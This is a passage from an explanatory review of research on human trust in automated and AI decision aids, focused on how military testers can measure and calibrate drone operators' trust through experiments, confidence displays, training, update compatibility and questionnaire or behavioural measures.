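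Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot shifted towards that option, as did ten of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets shifted again, though only about half of the 30 returned to their original position. Judging from these numbers, the cadets deferred to the robot about as much as to a person. But the groups were small, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have shifted only because they were asked to think again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured influence but could not measure overtrust.

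An AI can also influence people's decisions after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments in which people classified images. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors, and they went on making those errors when they later worked alone. In the third experiment, the errors did not decline over the unaided trials, and the bias spread to ambiguous images that fitted both categories equally well. The authors suggest that people had learned a new classification rule from the AI's output.

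This would weaken the operator's check on the machine. If a drone regularly mistakes a certain kind of tractor for a tank, its operator may learn to see those tractors as tanks, and then even a careful look at the video would not help. It also complicates a common trial design, in which the same crew works with the machine and then without it, because the crew may carry errors they picked up in the first part into the second.

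### Experience, stakes and undertrust

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how people responded.

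The sample is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign how much people knew about AI. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in education or confidence, which could produce part of the curve. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on technology generally, where ignorance can lead to fear and slight familiarity to overconfidence. Kahn worked on both publications, so neither is independent support for the other. Kahn and colleagues also report a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Similarly, a crew that trains on an advanced prototype could trust the cheaper production model too much.

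Other experiments have found aversion to machines that perform well. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make errors chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. This is the reverse of what happened in the smoke-filled building. The difference may arise partly because the people choosing a forecaster had time to think and an obvious alternative, while the evacuees had little of either.

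The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which Georgia Tech lists among the funders of the evacuation study, also paid for several experiments with simulated drones and missile defence. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes one in which 161 students each supervised four drones. The drones flew to targets by themselves, and software labelled each target as enemy or friendly. The student could accept the label unchecked or look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. In half the groups, all four drones were always right. In the others, one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time.

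When one of the four drones was unreliable, students who had received no information about accuracy gave all four similar trust ratings and checked their photographs at similar rates. The four drones together were right 92.5 per cent of the time, so a student who trusted each of them at that level would overtrust the unreliable one and undertrust the other three. Telling students the accuracy of each drone, and whether each of their answers was correct, brought their trust ratings closer to the drones' actual accuracy but did little to improve their performance.

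This disagrees with the laboratory studies that Lee and See reviewed, in which a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in the others. Shaw cites earlier work by Keller and Rice, which found that one unreliable aid lowered trust in the aids around it, and suggests that people may find it easier to judge machines separately when the machines are of different types. An operator would then find it hard to judge each drone separately in a swarm of identical ones. A trial in which every drone works equally well would not test whether she misjudges one drone by the performance of another.

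In another experiment, thirty people each received $50 and defended a no-fly zone for seven minutes in a simulated air battle. Each controlled four drones in one area, while an autonomous teammate controlled four in another. Half would lose $10 if they scored too low, and the other half $40. Those with $40 at risk intervened more often in the teammate's area and let fewer enemies through, but did not score significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people under high stakes may rely too little on automation and add needlessly to their own workload.

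The scoring rules make that conclusion less certain. A participant earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed a dangerous enemy in its own area, earned 30 if she destroyed it there herself, and lost 30 if it got through. If the teammate succeeds with probability p, leaving the enemy to it earns an average of 50p − 30(1 − p) points, or 80p − 30. Intervening earns 30 if it always works, so leaving the enemy to the teammate is better only when p is above 0.75. The points for less dangerous enemies give the same threshold. More enemies got through in the teammate's area than in the participant's, but without the teammate's success rate, it is unclear whether the participants who intervened trusted it too little or judged it correctly. The lower reward for intervening would also explain how they stopped more enemies without scoring higher.

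Trust can rise without any change in the machine. In another of these experiments, 60 people played a naval missile-defence game with a partner they believed was either a human or an autonomous agent. Researchers told some to treat the partner as a teammate and others to treat it as a tool. The teammate instruction raised ratings of trust and confidence but did not improve scores. In a second group of 60, a formal exercise in setting goals and clarifying roles before the game raised both trust and scores, compared with playing a cooperative puzzle game. Higher trust after team-building may therefore be justified in some cases, but a briefing that only calls the drone a teammate gives the crew no new reason to believe its proposals.

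### Danger, training and command

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence about causes. The constant routine made people worse at catching failures, and random advice made them abandon correct answers. The evidence is weaker where researchers measured a difference people already had, such as their knowledge of AI. Even a well-established effect may be stronger or weaker outside the laboratory, and three differences between the experiments and military service matter most.

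No participant was in real danger, since the smoke was artificial and the largest loss was $40. Real danger could increase or decrease reliance, because the people with more money at stake took over from the machine more often, while the people in the smoke followed it. Researchers can't test this directly because it would be unethical to expose volunteers to a risk of death.

Participants in these experiments received only brief training. Of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. Expertise did not appear to alter the results, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. The cadets' three months with an adviser were unusually long for this research but still much shorter than a career. Years of practice might teach operators where a machine fails, or might expose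 them to long periods without a failure.

The participants also had no commander. The robot in the drone-strike experiment told people that the final decision was theirs. A crew in the field may have orders to keep up with the machine's proposals, or a superior who asks why they rejected one. An officer who has just dealt with a wrongful strike may instead press them to rely on the machine less. None of these experiments varied the orders that people received, so they don't measure how much such pressure changes reliance.

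Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about research on degrees of automation, doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from the interaction of many parts. They would rather study work in realistic settings and draw design principles from it. If they are right, a test team should not use a detection rate from a student experiment to forecast a drone crew's performance. The team can still use the experiments to design its own trial, by keeping the software unchanged for a long period, giving the crew other work and staging a failure that they do not expect.

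## Experiments on bringing trust into line with performance

The simplest way to correct badly calibrated trust is to tell operators what the tests found. Shaw's students, who supervised four simulated drones, gave more accurate trust ratings once they knew how often each drone was right, but their performance hardly improved. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. Researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers helped, but participants were still right only 49.8 per cent of the time. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, anyone who accepted every answer would have scored about 26 percentage points higher. Participants who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from the AI, with the odds falling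 by about 42 per cent for each extra point of confidence.

The operator also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which proposals are wrong. If she knows that the drone is right 80 times in 100, she still has to judge whether it is right about a particular truck.

### Showing the system's current confidence

In McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

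The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, which suggests they treated doubtful advice as provisional. This is unusually good evidence because the participants were experienced pilots and the experiment measured stalls rather than questionnaire scores. But every pilot had some information about reliability, so the experiment does not show whether an overall figure is better than none.

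Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that a confidence score can improve trust without improving decisions. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker practised on 20 cases and then judged 40, gaining 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 for a wrong one. For each case, workers gave their own answer first and then chose between it and a model's. Some could see the model's prediction, while others had to choose without seeing it. Half the workers also saw a score showing how many times in ten the model was right about similar people.

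When workers saw the model's confidence score, they chose the model more often if its confidence was above 80 per cent, even when they could not see its prediction. Without the score, they chose it about equally often at high and low confidence. A commander deciding whether to launch a drone that has not yet proposed anything is in much the same position as workers who could not see the prediction.

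Yet the confidence score did not make the final answers more accurate. Working alone, the workers were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the model did better at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. If a model is right on 55 per cent of hard cases and an operator on 52 per cent, the operator loses three percentage points of accuracy by using her own judgement instead. Calibrated trust improves the outcome only if the operator has something better to rely on when the machine's confidence is low. For the drone operator, that might be a second camera or a patrol on the ground rather than another look at the same grainy picture.

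In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a bar chart instead of the score. The chart explained each prediction by showing how far each attribute, such as age or occupation, had pushed it up or down. It did not help them tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and their final answers were no more accurate than those of workers who saw only the prediction. With nine people in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Zhang and colleagues also recruited the explanation group separately rather than randomly assigning workers to the displays.

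In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made people more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8 per cent, about a point lower than before. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, explanations raised both trust and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues point out that people in that experiment became more willing to accept the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Accuracy rose because the model was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone only 51 per cent. The same increase in trust would reduce accuracy if the model were less accurate than its users.

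### Testing the confidence display

Zhang and colleagues checked beforehand that their model's confidence scores matched its actual accuracy, and they warn that not every model's scores do. Suppose the drone's display showed 90 per cent confidence for a large group of proposals on the test range, and 90 per cent of them were right. The crew then moves to a province full of tractors missing from the software's training data. The software still computes its confidence from the old patterns, so the display still shows 90 per cent, but only 70 per cent of those proposals are right.

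Suppose also that the operator checks proposals marked 90 per cent only briefly and catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, but checks those marked 70 per cent more carefully and catches 80 per cent. These figures are invented.

| Display shows | Proposals actually right | Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Share she catches | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 90% | 70% | 300 | 30% | 210 |
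| 70% | 70% | 300 | 80% | 60 |

Uncaught errors triple when the crew moves, even though the operator uses the display as its designers intended. A correct display would have reduced them to 60, because she would have known to check more carefully.

In an earlier icing study, Sarter found that pilots handled icing better with a decision aid than without one when its advice was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate advice did the most harm in unfamiliar icing conditions and with displays that told pilots what to do rather than describing the state of the aircraft. The experiment varied the advice itself rather than a confidence score, but a pilot who trusts a false score will take bad advice in much the same way.

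Testers can detect an error as large as the one in the example with a small test. They could take 50 proposals from the new province that the display marked 90 per cent, check which were right, and reject the display if ten or more were wrong. If the proposals are independent, a correct display would fail this test about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one that should have shown 70 per cent would fail about 96 per cent of the time.

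Experimenters should also check whether trust matches performance in each setting separately. A display fixed at 80 per cent would match the drone's average performance over desert and towns, but it would give the operator no reason to be more careful over towns.

### Showing plans and reasoning

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested whether operators make better decisions when they can see why a machine recommends something. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of information. The lowest level showed only basic plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, and the highest added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect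 speed. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

Performance and trust both rose with the level of information, while workload and response time did not. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), an Australian defence review of five such studies, reports that participants accepted 87 per cent of the agent's correct recommendations when they saw its reasons, about 11 points more than when they saw only the plan. The figure was 89 per cent when they also saw the uncertainties. These rates cover only the missions in which the agent was right. A person who accepted every recommendation would score 100 per cent on those missions and still get three missions in eight wrong, so the rise in overall performance is better evidence.

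It is harder to tell whether the higher trust was an improvement. The agent was equally accurate at all three levels, so participants' trust became better calibrated only if they had previously trusted it too little. Bhaskara reports that trust rose only when participants saw the uncertainties, which added just two points to correct acceptance.

The reasons probably helped because of the kind of mistake the agent made. An operator who knew what the commander wanted could notice that the agent's reasons did not reflect it. Workers predicting incomes had no such knowledge to compare with their bar charts.

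More detail can also make performance worse. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied how complacency is affected by how much of its reasoning an agent shows. In their team's convoy experiment, an agent recommended six route changes in each scenario, and four were right. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as dense fog, and some saw when the fog had been reported as well. According to Bhaskara, showing the reason only marginally improved correct acceptances and rejections, and adding the time of the report improved them no further. The time seems to have created ambiguity, perhaps because people could not tell whether fog reported an hour ago was still there. Bhaskara counts this experiment among those in which extra information made performance worse in some respect.

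The effect of agent transparency on trust varies between studies. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust rose when people saw an agent's reasoning but did not rise further when they also saw its uncertainty, the reverse of Mercado's result. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found no further rise when they added uncertainty, but Selkowitz worked on both papers, so the two findings are not fully independent. Designers therefore cannot assume that more transparency will change trust in a particular direction.

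An explanation may not repair trust after a robot makes a visible mistake. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes research led by Julia Wright on whether people who watched a robot make an error would see it as less reliable even when they had insight into its reasoning. Its title suggests that the error may matter more than the explanation. Some loss of trust is appropriate if the error reveals a fault that nobody has fixed.

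### Training that includes failures

Crews could instead learn about a machine's failures before they depend on it. They will see few failures in ordinary practice with a reliable machine, so instructors, like testers, have to stage some.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers exposed some participants to rare failures of the aid during training, and later measured how much information each person looked up before accepting its advice. People who had experienced the failures checked significantly more. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency but may not remove it.

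Checking more often is useful, but operators also need to know which cases to check. The workers predicting incomes learned after each of 20 practice cases and 40 scored ones whether the model had been right. Those without confidence scores still did not distinguish the cases in which it was reliable, possibly because they found no pattern in the many failures they had seen.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which people could learn when an AI makes mistakes. The AI judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. Players could learn the rule from the results, and found this easier when it involved fewer features and had no exceptions. This suggests that instructors should stage failures that show crews where the drone goes wrong,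 such as with tractors at dusk, as well as remind them that it can. Instructors should also tell crews how rare failures are in service, so that the staged ones do not teach them to distrust a reliable drone.

### Updates that move the errors

An operator who has learned where a machine fails is at risk when engineers change the software. In the same game, Bansal and colleagues had players judge 150 objects. Accepting the AI's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, while working out the answer by hand earned nothing. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, so a player who always accepted its answer would break even on average. After 75 objects, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For some players, the updated AI made fewer errors of the kind they knew, but for others it also made errors of a new kind.

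The first kind of update improved the team's performance, but the second made it worse than if the AI had not been updated, because players had to learn a new rule. At the experiment's pay rates, a player who knows exactly which 20 objects in 100 the old AI gets wrong can work those out by hand, accept the other 80 answers and earn $3.20. The new AI makes only 15 errors, but in the worst case all of them are among the 80 she accepts. She then gains $2.60 on 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones, which leaves her with 20 cents. She also still works out 20 objects by hand that the AI now gets right.

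Players in the game eventually adjusted because they found out immediately when they were wrong. A drone crew may not find out for weeks, if ever. If an update stops the drone mistaking tractors for tanks but leads it to mistake buses for troop carriers, the crew may keep scrutinising tractors and approving strikes on buses, and the crew's detection rate will fall.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example above it is 65/80, or 81 per cent. They simulated updates to models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, training the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000. Every new version performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. Many real updates involve a smaller increase in training data, so these scores may be unusually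 low.

Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The weight λ sets how much compatibility matters. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user. One test on census data treated household roles, such as wife or child, as separate users. One variant improved the trade-off by 72 per cent for one role, while another worsened it by about 22 per cent for a different role. Personalised updates could also leave two members of a crew with different versions of the same drone.

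Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining crews after each update is practical when updates are frequent, and note that developers often cannot summarise the changes in a way people understand. Whatever retesting the rules require, testers can run both versions on the same cases and list those that only the old one got right. The crew could use that list to see where its experience is now misleading, which a comparison of overall accuracy cannot show.

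### Interfaces that adjust during use

An adaptive interface would estimate how much the operator trusts the machine, compare this with how well the machine is performing, and intervene when the two diverge. Much of the work on this idea consists of proposals. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to recalibrate whenever a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. In 2025, Williams and colleagues fitted a trust model to people supervising simulated search robots. Such a model could supply the estimate of the operator's trust, but the interface would still need a way to correct that trust.

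Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, proposed detecting poorly calibrated trust from an operator's behaviour and correcting it while the system runs. They tested giving people a cue only when their trust seemed wrong. Those who received any kind of cue became better calibrated than those who received none.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot system that estimates a user's trust, compares it with the chatbot's trustworthiness, and warns users who trust it too much. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. The software estimated each person's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers and partly from their ratings. It did not use physiological signals. A hidden observer planted flaws in some answers and recorded evidence for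 and against the chatbot. The software combined this evidence into a score for the chatbot using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing conflicting evidence that allows for uncertainty. If a user's trust score exceeded the chatbot's score by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software classified the user as overtrusting and warned them to verify the output.

The warning had little effect. When it appeared alone, the user's estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps with overtrust. Estimated trust also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 planted flaws, so users often missed the flaws or did not mind them.

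Corrections to the chatbot's answers looked more effective, but they narrowed the gap in all six cases of overtrust by raising the estimate of the chatbot, not by making users more cautious. The observer recorded each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, so the chatbot's score rose automatically. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases. Explanations that added background without correcting anything raised trust in three of four cases of overtrust and narrowed the gap in only one. Ding and colleagues present the study as a trial of the software rather than a test of cause and effect, for which it had too few cases.

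A more basic problem is the chatbot's starting score. Ding and colleagues set it at 0.925, the language model's result on a general benchmark, so the software classified every user as undertrusting before the chatbot had answered a question. Users classified this way see a message that the system performs well in general and that they can rely on it. The message would therefore reassure a user who doubted the chatbot's legal work, based on a score that did not measure its performance on her task.

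## Measuring trust during a test

An interface that corrects an operator's trust needs a sound estimate of that trust, and so does a test team that wants to predict whether a crew will still catch the drone's errors after a year in service. Testers can ask operators how much they trust the drone, log how they respond to its proposals, or record signals such as eye movements and heart rate. Each of these measures is also affected by things other than trust.

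### Questionnaires

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for military testers, counts more than 60 questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and computers, and warns that their reliability and validity vary widely. It advises testers to decide first why they want to measure trust. A single-factor scale gives one overall level of trust, while a multi-factor scale can also show why a person trusts the system and in what ways.

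Testers also need to check what a scale's designers meant by trust. Razin and Alexander define it as a state in which a person gives the machine power over some of her goals, believing she could not have achieved them better herself. By this definition, an operator whose skills decline could come to trust the drone more without raising her opinion of its abilities. Lee and See's definition does not include a comparison with the operator's own ability.

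The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, also called the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Its 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", come from groups of words that people link with trust in machines. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so researchers commonly reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. Later factor analyses, including one in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), found two factors. An operator who is both confident in a system and suspicious of it can get the same average as one with no strong view, so testers should report trust and distrust scores separately.

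The 2025 paper also tested whether the scale responds to differences between systems. In each of two studies, 270 people in the United States read a short description of either a good or a bad version of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. In the first study, which varied the system's performance, scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good version. Scores also predicted people's intentions to use the system, even after the analysis controlled for their general tendency to trust machines. But these people had only read about a system, and they stated their intentions minutes after rating their trust. An operator who has used a drone for a month may not act as consistently with her ratings.

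The questionnaire may also push scores upwards. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) examined whether it biases people's answers. An upward bias would matter most if testers compared the score with a fixed standard, such as a contractually required average of 5 out of 7, and less if they were comparing two displays and it raised both scores equally.

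Answers to Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction (2016) are easier to compare with test results, because people estimate what percentage of the time the system will behave in a certain way, such as being reliable or predictable. If an operator expects the drone to be reliable 90 per cent of the time over towns and its proposals there are right 65 per cent of the time, the gap suggests overtrust. The test record may have no comparable figure for other items, such as responsiveness. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used 12 items from the scale and merged the positively worded ones into a single score because the answers to them overlapped so much, which suggests that participants may have been giving one general opinion several times.

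The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is shorter and comes from defence research. Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and evaluated it with separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. Four of its nine items concern how well the person understands the system, and five concern how well she thinks it performs. In both samples the answers fell into these two groups, and the scores predicted answers on related scales. Separate scores help a test team identify an operator who expects excellent performance but does not know the drone's limits, and who may need training. Other researchers have written a questionnaire for soldiers who work with armed robots.

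*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) checked whether TOAST scores match how people behave. In the study, 294 online workers sorted pictures of full bullet cartridges from those of empty casings, with optional help from software that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. Participants first decided for each picture whether to use the software, and later decided for four pictures at a time, with varying penalties for errors. On average, they settled into a steady pattern after about 15 of the 49 single-picture trials. Their TOAST scores at the end did not correlate with how much they relied on the software after settling.

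This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to predict reliance from a nine-item form, but the form may still measure trust, because people also rely on machines for other reasons, such as boredom. A person could also score high on one subscale and low on the other, which a combined score would hide. Someone who fully understands that the software is right only 60 per cent of the time should score high on understanding and low on performance, and should use it sparingly.

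A long questionnaire has to wait for a break in the mission, by which time trust may have changed. The 2025 validation paper therefore offers a three-item version of the Jian scale. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) used a single rating from 1 to 5, which participants could change with a keystroke at any time. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, but participants often ignored it until a researcher reminded them, so the method was more intrusive than it sounds. Asking operators twice a minute whether they trust the drone might also remind them that it can be wrong and make them more vigilant than crews in service. Testers could check for this by leaving the question out for half the crews.

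### What operators do with a recommendation

Hartzler and colleagues treat accepting a recommendation without reading it (compliance) as a sign of high trust, reading it before deciding (verification) as a sign of moderately low trust, and dismissing it unread (rejection) as a sign of very low trust. Operators of an autonomous machine can also take over by resuming manual control. These terms are not standard. Scielzo and Lin use "compliance" to mean the percentage of recommendations that people followed, so a test report should define the word before giving a figure for it.

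In Hartzler and colleagues' experiment, 28 people used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Five of the participants had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. The software suggested flight paths, some good and some leading through smoke or out of the search area. Participants read 81.1 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. As the researchers expected, people accepted suggestions unread more often when they had reported high trust. However, the significance test treated 749 responses from the 28 people as independent, which makes the link look more certain than it is.

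The researchers suspect that people checked so often because they had time to. A busier crew might accept more suggestions without trusting them more. Takeovers are just as ambiguous. An operator may resume control because she distrusts the machine or because she wants to keep in practice.

Testers can learn more from these logs if they know which proposals were wrong. In this invented example, the drone makes 1,000 proposals in a trial, 100 of them wrong, and a careful operator responds as follows.

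| | Wrong proposals | Right proposals |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects | 80 | 20 |
| She approves | 20 | 880 |

She approves 900 proposals, or 90 per cent. Another operator might have the same approval rate but reject only 10 of the wrong proposals, along with 90 of the right ones. He rejects one proposal in ten whether it is right or wrong, which is no better than choosing at random.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to accept. It uses the detection rate d, which is 80/100 for the careful operator, and the wrong-override rate a, which is 20/900. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Then

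sensitivity = z(d) − z(a)

readiness to accept = −½ × [z(d) + z(a)]

Sensitivity is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as she gets better at telling wrong proposals from right ones. Readiness to accept is zero when she is as likely to approve a wrong proposal as to reject a right one, and rises as she demands stronger evidence before rejecting a proposal.

| Operator | Approval rate | d | a | Sensitivity | Readiness to accept |
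|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 80% | 2.2% | 2.85 | 0.58 |
| Guessing | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Careful, six months later | 94.8% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.85 | 1.42 |

After six months, the careful operator can tell good proposals from bad ones as well as before, but she now rejects only those she is nearly sure are wrong. Wrong strikes rise from 20 to 50, while her approval rate rises by only about five percentage points. If engineers had instead halved the drone's errors and she had kept her old habits, her approval rate would have risen to about 94 per cent and wrong strikes would have fallen to 10. A tester who saw only an approval rate in the mid-nineties could not tell whether the drone had improved or the operator had become less watchful.

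Even the full table does not prove that she overtrusts the drone. In the standard model, an operator who wants to minimise the total cost of errors should reject a proposal when

P(evidence if wrong) / P(evidence if right) > [(1 − f) / f] × [cost of a wrong override / cost of an uncaught failure]

where f is the drone's failure rate. The careful operator's behaviour implies that her threshold for this ratio rose from about 5 to about 57 over the six months. If the old threshold was the best one for a drone that is wrong one time in ten, the new one would suit a drone that is wrong about one time in a hundred. She may have come to believe that the drone is that good, which would be overtrust. Or she may know its true failure rate and have started to worry more about letting tanks escape, perhaps because her commander complained about one. Her approvals and rejections would be the same either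 way. Testers could help to settle the matter by asking her how many of the next 100 proposals she expects to be wrong.

The method also assumes that the operator looks at the evidence. An operator who stops watching the video will lose sensitivity as well as change her threshold, so testers should log which videos she opened. They need many wrong proposals to estimate one person's sensitivity and threshold, but staging many failures makes her more watchful. Pooling results from several operators gives more data but hides differences between them.

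### Eye movements, heart rate and real-time estimates

A physiological measure could track trust without interrupting the operator. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, looked for one in eye-tracking data from 22 of Hartzler and colleagues' participants. They trained software to classify each trust rating as low or high for that person, using the person's gaze over the preceding 30 seconds. Gaze tended to wander more widely across the screen before low ratings. The best classifier was right 76 per cent of the time, and Gibbs and colleagues describe gaze as a reliable way to identify trust.

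Their other figures undermine this claim. The classifier found all the low-trust cases (a recall of 1.00), but only 76 per cent of the cases it labelled low were in fact low (a precision of 0.76). Its accuracy was also 76 per cent. Allowing for rounding, these three figures are possible together only if the classifier labelled every case low. In that case it used nothing from the eye tracker, and its accuracy was simply the share of ratings that were low. The other types of classifier scored between 70 and 74 per cent, worse than always answering "low". A version meant to work on people whose data it had not seen also performed poorly. Scielzo, who worked on the gaze study, and Lin nevertheless cite it as a model that could classify trust accurately.

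Gibbs and colleagues mention an earlier study by Choo and Nam that reached 94 per cent accuracy with recordings of brain activity. Testers would need to know how common each level of trust was in those data to judge whether 94 per cent is impressive.

Scielzo and Lin ran their experiment in an F-16 simulator, with 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions against air defences, with four simulated uncrewed aircraft that combined their sensor data to judge whether a radar track was a real target or a decoy. A tablet in the cockpit showed the system's confidence and collected live trust ratings from 1 to 5. Average ratings were 3.82 in missions where the system was mostly accurate and 2.37 where it was mostly inaccurate. These averages correlated at 0.59 with the merged Schaefer score, so the two measures overlapped but were not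 interchangeable.

The live ratings had no significant relationship with how well participants identified targets. Hartzler and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between trust and performance. The Schaefer score did correlate with correct identification, at 0.41, but this does not show that trust improved performance, because an accurate system both helps people identify targets and leads them to trust it more. To test whether trust improves performance, researchers would have to compare people who trusted the same system to different degrees while its accuracy stayed the same.

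The physiological results were weaker still. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands, and the researchers could use only the pilots' heart-rate data. During the mission, messages told each pilot whether he had identified a track correctly. The researchers compared heart rate within 30 seconds before or after each message with heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A pilot's heart rate might also change because he has just learned that he bombed a decoy, regardless of how much he trusts the system. Scielzo and Lin call the relationship preliminary and do not report how accurately heart rate could classify trust.

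Software can also estimate trust from the machine's recent performance. Williams and colleagues fitted such a model to supervisors of simulated search robots and sorted them into three groups. About 59 per cent gained and lost trust at similar rates, 33 per cent lost it faster than they gained it, and 8 per cent gained it faster. Models fitted to one person's first session sometimes predicted the second badly, and two of the three group models had smaller worst-case errors. If an operator's responses change that much between sessions on the same day, a model fitted during a trial may not describe that operator a year later.

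### Should testers score trust at all?

It is reasonable to argue that testers should report only the machine's trustworthiness and the team's performance, and leave out the operators' trust. A commander needs to know how many failures get past the crew, and testers can count those directly. Trust ratings did not track performance in the tornado experiment, and TOAST scores did not track reliance in the sorting task. A target for trust could even do harm, because a contractor might meet it by changing the briefing without changing the drone. In one of the Air Force experiments that Shaw describes, telling people to treat their partner as a teammate raised trust without improving scores.

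Razin and Alexander argue that researchers have validated ways to measure trust and that ignoring it can have serious consequences, though they acknowledge that some people doubt whether trust is measurable or worth measuring. Their main example of these consequences is the Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after their training had taught them to trust it.

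Razin and Alexander also reject the myth that a transparent, fair or trustworthy system always wins the right amount of trust, so testers cannot inspect the system and skip the questionnaire. Explanations can confuse operators, and the appearance of transparency can reassure people who never examine what it reveals. Fairness may matter greatly to the public but have little effect on an operator in the middle of a mission. Razin and Alexander add that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should compare trust with the system's trustworthiness, repeatedly if the system keeps learning or changing.

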